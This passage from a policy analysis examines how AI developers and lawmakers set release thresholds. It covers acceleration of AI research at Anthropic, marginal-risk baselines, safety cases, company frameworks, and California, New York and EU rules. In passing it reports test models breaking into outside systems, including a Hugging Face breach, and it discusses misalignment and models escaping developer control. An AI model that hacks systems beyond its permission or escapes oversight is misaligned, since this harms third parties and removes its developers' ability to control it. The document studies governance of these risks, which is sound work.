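Uneven abilities make it hard to choose which score to use. On a test of practical problems in virology, leading models in the spring of 2026 scored about 52%, compared with about 22% for human experts. All of them would have exceeded a threshold set at expert level. But OpenAI judged that one of these models, GPT-5.5, gave only "modest" help with biology overall. Anterola and colleagues would set the threshold at the stages where attackers get stuck, such as obtaining materials, and ignore gains at stages that are already easy.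 They found no test of the final stage, delivering the weapon, so a developer would have good measurements of some abilities but no measurement of one that matters more.

### Thresholds on the speed of progress

Developers also set thresholds on how fast AI is improving. If AI systems do much of AI research, new models may arrive faster than anyone can build defences, and developers may understand each one less well. Nobody has a usable way to estimate the resulting harm in expected deaths or dollars, so Anterola and colleagues compare the speed of progress with its past trend.

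Three developers define accelerated AI progress differently. Anthropic's threshold applies if the company observes or expects two years of ordinary progress in one year, and AI is plausibly a substantial cause. OpenAI's applies if a model allows a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and this continues for several months. Google DeepMind refers only to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates".

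The first two can require the same amount of extra progress. If *r* is the ordinary progress in a year:

- Anthropic: one year at 2*r* gives 2*r* − *r* = *r* more than usual.
- OpenAI: three months at 5*r* gives (5*r* − *r*) × 3/12 = *r* more than usual.

Anterola and colleagues propose the faster and shorter version as a minimum that all three companies should be able to accept. A developer would cross this threshold if its progress, measured over at least three months, was at least five times the trend.

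They then apply it to Claude Mythos Preview. The scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale.

| | Scores | Days between releases | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend: Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 122 to 138 | 357 | 16.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview | 145 to 161 | 134 | 43.6 |

Both gains are 16 points, so the ratio of the speeds is 357/134, or 2.66. This is well below the proposed limit of 5, and Mythos Preview would have needed a score of about 175 to reach that limit. The ratio is 3.29 when measured from Claude Opus 4.6, which came out 61 days before Mythos Preview.

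The choice of five times over two times matters more than it appears from the algebra. In those 134 days, Anthropic gained about 10 points more than the trend predicts. At that pace, it would have gained 27 extra points in a year, well over the 16 that both definitions require. It would have crossed its own threshold of two times without coming near the proposed threshold of five times.

The proposal sensibly calculates the trend from fixed years. If analysts kept updating the trend, a steady acceleration would raise the baseline along with the score, and models might never cross the threshold. The measurement is fragile, though, because the researchers read the scores off a chart and based the trend on two models. If the earlier gain had been 14 points instead of 16, the ratio would be about 3.0. A developer could also delay a release to spread the gain over more days.

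The test is also retrospective, because Mythos Preview could not help with the research that produced it. Anterola and colleagues see this as a reason for every company to accept the threshold. It also means the warning comes after the speed-up has begun.

### Anthropic crosses its own threshold

Events in 2026 showed how hard it is to tell when a developer has crossed such a line. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version of the same report gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that in early November the company warned investors it might soon reach the threshold, though it had not found that any current model exceeded it. On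 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on the models it expected and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models.

Between those two statements, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published the results of eleven weeks of work inside the company. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the range behind that figure:

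| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 unsurprising |
| Anthropic's scores on the index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same scores under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Either could make the acceleration look larger than it is.

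The measurements could not settle whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold of 2, which falls in the middle of a range from 1.3 to 3. Because the definition uses the word "expects", the company could act anyway, which is sensible for a warning sign. Even the top of METR's range, however, is far below the limit under Anterola and colleagues' standard.

Outsiders have little chance of checking any of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the removal makes the work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up could give others "a roadmap" to go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints his full reply.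 His reason for secrecy is fair, but the secrecy removes much of the appeal of a threshold that was supposed to be easier to verify than an estimate of harm.

A model can cross the threshold without being too dangerous to release. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models as of 15 July had already crossed it, yet agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI*, the planned response is better protection against theft and closer monitoring of AI development inside the company. A developer can use a threshold like this to judge when to take more care, but it still has to decide what would make it stop.

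### Marginal risk: compared with what?

A developer can ask how much risk its release adds instead of stating how much total risk is acceptable. The difficulty is choosing what to compare the release with.

Suppose the yearly chance of a serious attack would be 1% in a world without AI. Open-weight models that are already available raise it to 3%, and rivals' hosted models raise it to 4%. A new model would raise it to 4.5%. (These numbers are also invented.)

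| Baseline | Risk before release | Risk the release adds |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1% | 3.5 points |
| Existing open-weight models | 3% | 1.5 points |
| All existing models | 4% | 0.5 points |
| A rival's similar model, assumed to be coming anyway | 4.5% | 0 |

Every row describes the same release into the same world, so a developer that can choose the row can make the added risk look large or nonexistent. The last row also needs an expected date for the rival's release. If the rival's model is three months away, the new release still brings three months of extra risk, and the forecast may be wrong.

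The idea became prominent in the debate over open weights. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) objected that warnings about open models often described a possible misuse without showing that the models made it easier than existing tools did. They wanted assessors to establish the existing risk and defences before looking for evidence of added risk, and found that much of the research had not done this. They are right, because withholding a model inconveniences researchers without protecting anyone if a library book gives an attacker the same help. RAND's 2024 trial of biological attack plans made this kind of comparison.

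In early 2024 the natural baseline for comparison was a search engine or a textbook, but now it is often another AI model, as in Anthropic's defence of Fable 5 in June 2026. Anthropic may well have been right about that jailbreak, but if every developer makes the same comparison, the result is the slippery slope that Raman and colleagues warned about.

If ten developers each release a model that adds half a percentage point to the risk left by the last release, the total risk rises by five points, even though each developer can truthfully report a small increase. A rule that lets each release add up to one point would allow all ten. If the one-point limit instead applied to the total increase since a fixed date before the first release, it would stop the third model, which would bring that increase to 1.5 points.

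The third developer will reasonably complain that its model adds no more risk than the first one did. If the first two developers published their weights, stopping the third also does nothing about the risk those two have already added. A fixed date prevents the drift only by setting a total added risk for all developers to share. Somebody has to decide that this total should be one point, and that total is itself a risk limit.

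### When a rival has fewer safeguards

Some developers' policies account for what rivals do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has an appendix of commitments related to competitors, and OpenAI accounts for other developers' behaviour by considering marginal risk. Such a clause may let a developer relax a safeguard once a rival has released a comparable model without it.

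Anthropic's earlier policy listed the safeguards required at each level of capability and committed the company to pause if it could not meet them (Williams and Freund, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). The company later dropped the pledge to pause. One executive said it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead" (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*).

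The executive's argument has some merit. Suppose five developers offer models that are equally useful for fraud, and one of them adds strict filters. The fraudsters switch to the other four, so fraud hardly falls. The careful developer loses customers, and perhaps some of the money it would have spent on safety research.

That reasoning depends on attackers being able to switch to another developer's model. It is much weaker if the careful developer has the most capable model, because attackers would then have to use a less capable one. It also doesn't cover dangers that come from the developer's own systems. A rival's carelessness does not make it less likely that thieves will steal this developer's weights, or that its model will act against instructions while doing research. A reasonable clause would therefore apply only to harms for which the developer can show that a substitute exists.

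Even then, the clauses can let two developers keep relaxing their safeguards without either breaking its policy. One relaxes a safeguard because its rival has, and the rival then cites that decision when it relaxes another. Anterola and colleagues want common minimum thresholds that outsiders can audit, partly to prevent such a race to the bottom.

A conditional promise can also lead to more restraint if enough companies make it. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a voluntary global slowdown in September 2026, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call. Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump opposed it. But thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's securities filing as a commitment to host outside evaluators on its own and to do the rest only if the whole industry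 does. Promises like that change little until someone coordinates the companies and verifies that they have acted.

### What a safety case has to prove

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Britain formally introduced the method for its nuclear industry in 1965, and other industries, including carmaking and healthcare, have since taken it up. A very short one for a frontier model might look like this, with invented details:

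- **Claim:** Public access to this model for one year is acceptably safe with respect to biological weapons.
- **Argument:** A novice would need the model's help at several stages of an attack. The classifiers reliably block that help at two of them, even against determined users. The release therefore adds at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of an attack.
- **Evidence:** Trials with novices, attempts by hired experts to defeat the classifiers, and records from monitoring.

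The argument shows why the test results matter and gives critics something specific to dispute, such as whether hired experts try as hard as a real attacker would. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise one published AI example for omitting the argument and attaching evidence directly to the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack".

A reader who accepts every step of the invented case still has to decide whether 1 in 100,000 is low enough. The claim uses the word "acceptably", but the trials and monitoring records cannot establish what level of risk is acceptable. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is laid out claim by claim in much the same way. Its claims include that expected harm from known misalignment (a model acting on aims its developer did not intend) "is low", and that catastrophic harm from a hidden and pervasive form of it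 is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Two people could agree with both claims and disagree about whether to release the model. Feakins and colleagues explain that the industries that developed safety cases set an acceptable level of risk, among other steps, before making the argument.

Writing the argument down does make it easier for outsiders to find its weak points, because they can examine reasoning that a list of test scores would not show. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the part of an earlier Anthropic report that dealt with automated research and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, the company had relied on a staff survey whose size and wording made it poor evidence about the overall risk.

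### Can a safety case keep up with AI?

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety at the University of York, think AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" without most of the method. Engineers start a safety case when they start designing a system and maintain it until they retire the system, so it influences their decisions throughout. AI researchers mostly start theirs once a model exists, and argue that the model is safe because testers found nothing seriously wrong. Nobody would accept that argument for an aircraft engine, which people trust partly because of tests but mainly because of design decisions that made failure unlikely. For AI, such decisions might include changing a model's training to limit what it can do with dangerous biology.

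AI researchers recommend safety cases because other industries have used them successfully. The critics also argue that this success is no reason to expect the AI version to work if it leaves out the practices those industries rely on. This seems right, though it doesn't show that a version that included them would work for AI.

Others doubt the method itself. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has argued that safety cases have bad effects on how developers think, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Bowen and colleagues object that a developer could present one convincing case and then stop testing. Feakins and colleagues reply that both objections describe safety cases done badly. Safety engineers call the result "paper safety", meaning a document that merely approves a decision already made. The team behind a proper safety case collects evidence throughout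 development and keeps revising the case after release.

The York researchers argue that safety cases suit a technology that changes this fast because they are more flexible than fixed standards, and their authors can adapt the argument to each system. But somebody has to check each new argument, and that takes time. METR's review of Anthropic's claims about its July models came out on 5 November. By then, going by dates in The Indian Express, Anthropic had finished training at least two newer models.

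Maintaining a safety case throughout development would help somewhat, because arguments about how a company trains, secures and monitors its models can carry over to the next model even when test results cannot. But these arguments carry over only if the next model resembles the last, and that assumption is most likely to fail when ability jumps suddenly. A developer could therefore state in each safety case the test score at which it expires, which is a good use for a capability threshold.

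## What do developers and the law now require before release?

Developers wrote most of the rules that now apply before a release. METR proposed frontier safety policies in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, and Anthropic published the first one that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised governments that they would each publish one. They also promised to name the thresholds at which they would consider a severe risk intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep the risk below those thresholds. They could define the thresholds by capabilities, risk estimates, safeguards or the setting in which people use the model. Nobody could penalise a company for breaking these promises.

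Laws in California and the European Union now make parts of these policies enforceable. But neither the developers nor the lawmakers have said how large a chance of catastrophe is acceptable.

### What the developers have promised

The table below compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's two frameworks, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* and xAI's June 2026 framework. The last row covers a framework that the Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote with Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation. An asterisk marks a detail from the 2025 version of a developer's framework.

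| Developer and version | Harms covered | What counts as severe | Tiers and actions | Who decides | Do benefits or rivals count? | Numerical tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI, automated research | "Catastrophic" in its plain meaning | Four capability thresholds. The company follows its published plans and reports the remaining risk. | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Both | None |
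| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too. | Leadership, advised by a Safety Advisory Group | Rivals | None |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation, loss of control | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage | Three tiers, except for manipulation. No deployment while residual risk exceeds "acceptable" levels. | The company, advised by the same group | Neither is part of the release test | None |
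| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation, misalignment and automated research | Severe harm, with no figure | Critical capability levels. Safeguards and a safety case before wide release.* | Internal governance bodies* | Rivals* | None |
| Meta, April 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control | Named catastrophic outcomes | High: no release until safeguards lower the risk. Critical: stop development.* | Senior leaders* | Benefits, and what existing tools already allow* | None |
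| xAI, June 2026 | Malicious use, loss of control | Includes California's legal definition* | Test scores that a model must meet before release* | Staff named as "risk owners"* | Benefits* | For test scores only* |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, 2025 | Seven areas, from cyberattacks to persuasion and collusion between AI systems | Outcomes beyond an "intolerable" red line | Green: routine deployment with monitoring. Yellow: stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. Red: suspend development. | The developer that adopts it | Neither is part of the zones | None |

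Only xAI gives a numerical limit, and it applies to test scores. In August 2025, xAI (2025) set a criterion that allowed release only if the model answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests, such as questions about making biological weapons. An engineer can check that easily, but it is a poor measure of harm. If each attempt had an independent 1 in 20 chance of success, someone who tried 20 times would have a 64% chance of getting at least one answer, and real attackers learn from their failures.

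In every row, the company makes the release decision itself. Anthropic has the most unusual arrangement, with an extra check on the argument developers are most tempted to misuse, which is that other companies' models are just as risky. Its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide, but if they rely heavily on this argument, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that elects part of the board, must also approve.

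Anthropic explains in each of its regular risk reports whether it believes the benefits justify the risks. xAI's 2025 policy gave the more specific example of a model with a high risk of cyber misuse that might still be worth releasing if it helped defenders more than attackers. Neither company explains how it would compare software repairs with deaths.

Two of the definitions compare a model with a fixed point in the past. OpenAI judges whether a model gives novices meaningful help with a biological weapon by comparing it with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of weapon uses a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as its baseline. A fixed date keeps each new model from raising the baseline and making the next one look harmless. However, both companies' policies take rivals into account, so present-day conditions can still affect what they do about a model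 that has crossed the threshold.

Harms without a unit of measurement get little attention. Anthropic and Meta leave political manipulation out of these policies, though they may deal with it elsewhere. OpenAI includes it in its governance framework but sets no tiers for it, calls the approach "exploratory" and expects to rely mostly on monitoring after release. The Shanghai framework sets lines for persuasion. When the laboratory tested leading models in 2025, none crossed a red line in any area, but most were in the yellow zone for persuasion. Under the framework, developers should control the deployment of models in that zone, but many of these models were already public. The laboratory has continued the tests, most recently in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026).

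### Which promises have weakened?

Anthropic has retreated the furthest. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still contained a pledge to hold back models the company could not make acceptably safe. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced that pledge with two lists, one of what it plans to do whatever its rivals do, and one of what it thinks the whole industry should do, which it "cannot commit to following" alone.

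What Anthropic plans to do itself sometimes falls well short of what it recommends for the industry. For a model that could replace the rare experts needed to design a new biological weapon, Anthropic plans protections at least as strong as those it already uses for simpler weapons, applied to more kinds of request. For the industry, it recommends security that would probably stop even well-funded attackers from stealing the model, roughly the fourth of five levels defined by RAND. The new policy lists the safeguards Anthropic considers necessary but says it may go ahead without them, whereas a reader of the old policy could have expected it to wait until they were in place.

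Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both of which involve a "highly capable" model, meaning one that has crossed its threshold for automated research:

- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** It will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- **Every competitor at that level has strong safeguards.** It will delay until its own are at least as good.

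Neither promise covers the situation that seems most likely, in which a rival is close behind and has weaker safeguards. In that case, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing if that would make its models safer. The first promise may matter soon, because Anthropic said on 10 November that it had met the threshold for automated research, based on the models it expects rather than its current ones. But that promise applies only if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up, and a company can rarely be sure of that.

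Other parts of the policy are stricter than before, so outsiders can now learn more about how Anthropic decides, though they have fewer promises to hold it to. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months, and must say when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk other companies' models already pose. An outside reviewer must examine any report that covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information. Since April, the trust has been able to demand a review of any report and approve the choice of reviewers. Anthropic also commissions a yearly check of whether it followed its procedures.

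OpenAI's record is also mixed. Its 2025 framework lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* links this new clause to growing competitive pressure. Before adjusting its requirements, OpenAI must announce the change and conclude that it would not meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. These conditions would slow a race to the bottom, but the last is a low standard if the rival has hardly any safeguards.

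Google DeepMind and Meta have mostly added to their policies. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside assessment, credits the April 2026 version with a new set of capability levels and a higher standard of security against insiders and well-funded criminals. It criticises the new governance section as thin and says the framework still relies on internal judgment. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) presents the company's update as broader and more rigorous, and Meta now covers the risk of loss of control. xAI has rewritten its framework twice since August 2025, first to comply with California's law and then to include terms from the EU's code of practice.

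### How outsiders grade the policies

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* grades developers' policies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It uses 65 criteria in four groups: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. Total scores for twelve companies, published in December 2025, ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing policy on every criterion would have scored only 52%. The policies most commonly lacked a numerical risk tolerance, a capability threshold at which development would pause, and a systematic search for unknown risks.

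These scores measure what companies have written down, so a careful company with a short policy would score badly. A company could also score well with a detailed policy that it ignores. The criteria favour numbers, and Koessler and colleagues would object that a numerical tolerance is little use when nobody can estimate the risk. But the second gap does not depend on numbers, since most companies have not said even in words what would make them stop.

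The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) compares companies' policies with the EU code's requirement for measurable limits on acceptable risk, and the institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compares them with the requirement to base release decisions on those limits. Only five of the eight companies reviewed had a policy to compare. The three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, had none.

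The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is a general report card that covers much more than these policies. For this edition, as for earlier ones, researchers collected evidence on a fixed list of indicators and an independent panel reviewed it. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI had the best overall grade, a C+. Google DeepMind got a C, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek and Z.ai each got a D, and Alibaba Cloud got a D−.

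Any such grade goes out of date quickly. The institute compared five policies in November 2025. The companies had replaced four of them by the following July, and OpenAI was rewriting the fifth by August. A customer or regulator who uses last year's score may be relying on promises the company no longer makes.

### Two strong models in April 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each had a new model that could sometimes complete an attack on a simulated company network without help. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected companies and software maintainers, through Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software before attackers had a similar model. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public with extra safeguards against cyber misuse.

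OpenAI's decision followed its tiers. It rated GPT-5.5 High for cybersecurity, and its framework allows a High model to be released publicly once the safeguards are good enough. Anthropic was stricter and held Mythos Preview back, although nothing in its policy required it to. None of the policy's four thresholds concerns cyberattacks.

Mythos Preview had completed the simulated attack in six of ten tries and GPT-5.5 in two of ten, but if the two models were equally good, a gap at least that wide would appear by chance about one time in six. Anterola and colleagues propose a rule that applies once a model can complete the attack at all, so both models would have crossed its threshold. The test results alone don't explain why one model was released to the public and the other wasn't.

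Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later listed the delay of Mythos among the choices that had hurt the company. thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, agrees that these choices hurt Anthropic but thinks that other considerations forced several of them. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a choice was forced, which is a weakness of leaving such decisions to a company's discretion. Without a rule, a company that restricts one model can still release the next, and two months later Anthropic did put Fable 5, a model of the same class, on public sale behind classifiers.

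OpenAI's rule faced a harder test on August 7, when the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that a coming model, Astra, had reached Critical, the top tier. Under its framework, OpenAI had to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. Around the same time, it was dealing with a breach of the AI platform Hugging Face by other models it had been testing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites both events as reasons to strengthen the company's safeguards.

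OpenAI paused some, but not all, of its training and research. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI stopped one kind of training for two weeks. In mid-August it was still holding back its largest planned training run and many research projects related to Astra and cybersecurity until they could meet a tougher security standard. Its new monitoring required about 20% more computing power, according to Constantin.

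On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical, its first model to get that rating. Two days later it published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and began the release. Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* reports that some cybersecurity customers got access first and that other paying customers would follow, except those on the cheapest plan.

Less than four weeks passed between the first warning and release to the first customers. In a grid like the hypothetical developer's, the top tier rules out release, whereas OpenAI's allows it if OpenAI judges its own safeguards strong enough. The rule still made OpenAI stop work and explain itself in public, which a company with no cyber threshold would not have had to do.

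OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework just as its models were approaching or crossing the framework's thresholds. It had a decent reason, because much of the text dated from 2023 and OpenAI had learned a good deal since then. But this is also when a company has the most to gain from a looser limit. OpenAI applied the old thresholds to Astra, so the rewriting didn't change that rating. A regulator could require that any new threshold apply only to models whose training starts after the change.

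### California and New York

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It covers developers that use more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model, and most of its duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for catastrophic risk and follow it, publish a report when they release a new model, and tell the state about serious safety incidents.

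The law's definition of catastrophic risk has a cause as well as a size. More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, count only if they come from a single incident to which a model materially contributed in one of these ways:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
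- escaping the control of its developer or user

The definition therefore excludes the slow erosion of trust in elections. The second item may also exclude a cyberattack in which a criminal directs the model through each step, because a human is overseeing the model.

The law also excludes harm from information that people could find in similar form somewhere other than an AI model, such as in a library book. Legislators have thus chosen a strict baseline for marginal risk, under which a developer cannot claim that its model is harmless on the grounds that a rival's model gives the same answer.

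The law sets no limit on the risk itself. A company could publish a framework that accepts a 1 in 100 chance of a catastrophe each year and still comply. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it accurately said that developers would be publicly accountable for the commitments in their own frameworks or pay penalties. The maximum penalty is $1 million for each violation.

This gives companies a reason to promise less. Anthropic and OpenAI have each responded by keeping two documents, a legal one and a voluntary one. Anthropic says its compliance framework covers cyberattacks, which its voluntary policy leaves out, as well as weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI and loss of control, and includes a tiered system for judging models. But Nathan Calvin, a policy advocate whose criticisms thezvi reprints, calls it a weaker alternative with no binding rules on internal use. OpenAI says its governance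 framework is the document that meets California's requirement, so that is the one the state would enforce. The Preparedness Framework, which led OpenAI to pause work on Astra, remains voluntary.

New York nearly went further. The RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it in June 2025, would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of killing or seriously injuring 100 people or causing $1 billion in damage. This would have been a real limit, although courts would have had to decide what "unreasonable" meant. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on condition that the legislature bring it close to California's law. The amended act drops the ban on release, uses the 50-person trigger, and is due to take effect in January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a serious incident, and penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation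 and $3 million for later ones.

### The European Union's code and its enforcement

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. A code of practice, finished in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign has to show by other means that it complies with the act.

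The code comes closest to the method of risk tiers. For each systemic risk, a developer first estimates the probability and severity of harm. It may express the result as a score, a matrix or a probability distribution, either in words, such as "unlikely" and "high impact" in a matrix, or in numbers, such as percentages and losses in euros. The code therefore allows the kind of matrix that Cox and Krisper criticise, and it does not rule out the reversals they found.

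The developer then compares the risk with tiers it has defined in advance. The tiers must be measurable, refer to what the model can do, and include at least one that the model has not reached. They may also refer to estimates of harm, but need not. The developer must leave a safety margin for errors in its tests, changes in the risk and possible failures of its safeguards. It may go ahead only if it finds every systemic risk acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it, and then assess the risk again.

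Under its governance framework, for example, OpenAI treats a threshold as crossed when it cannot rule out that a model has crossed it. It also assumes that its tests show the least a model can do, because users may later find ways to get more out of it. These margins are sensible, but they apply to capability. OpenAI has not said what chance of 50 deaths would be unacceptable, so it does not say how far below that chance it intends to stay.

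OpenAI's description of what Astra can do closely matches the top of the three cyber tiers in its governance framework. If Astra is in that tier, OpenAI needs to add a fourth, because the code requires at least one tier to remain unreached. This requirement makes developers think about the next danger before it arrives, but it also means that a developer that reaches the top tier must add another and does not automatically have to stop.

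METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025) is a sample policy, based mainly on the code, for an imaginary company. It has blank sections for the company to fill in, and METR warns that it does not consider the example state of the art. A document can follow the code's outline closely and still leave the hardest choice to whoever completes it.

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the act's rules for these models. It can evaluate a model, require safeguards, restrict the model's availability on the European market or withdraw it, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum fine is $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation. A signatory has to send the Commission's AI Office a report on each new model by the time it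 releases the model in Europe, but doesn't have to wait for approval.

| Rule | Who sets the acceptable risk? | What can happen to a developer that exceeds it? |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | The developer | Criticism |
| California's SB 53, in force | The developer | A fine if it broke its own framework |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The developer | A fine if it broke its own framework |
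| EU AI Act and code, enforceable since August 2026 | The developer, subject to the Commission's judgment | A fine, restrictions or withdrawal from the market |

Europe is the only place where a public authority can tell a company that its limit is too loose. It is still unclear how the Commission will use that power. The Commission was in talks with Anthropic and OpenAI by the end of August, after both companies disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems during tests, according to CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents*. In early December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned formal investigations of both companies. Because the incidents happened during testing, these cases may do more to settle whether the act covers models before release than how much risk a release may carry.

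The United States has no federal law that sets release criteria. CNA reports that the Trump administration has finalised voluntary cybersecurity tests. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called for legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and evaluators working inside the companies, and would limit how fast AI may improve itself. Amodei's company had also shared a draft bill with Congress, and the draft leaked. Calvin objects that the bill would override much of state law and set a very high bar for the federal government to block a dangerous model. If he is right, it would strengthen the duty to assess risk but make it harder for anyone except the developer to act on the result.
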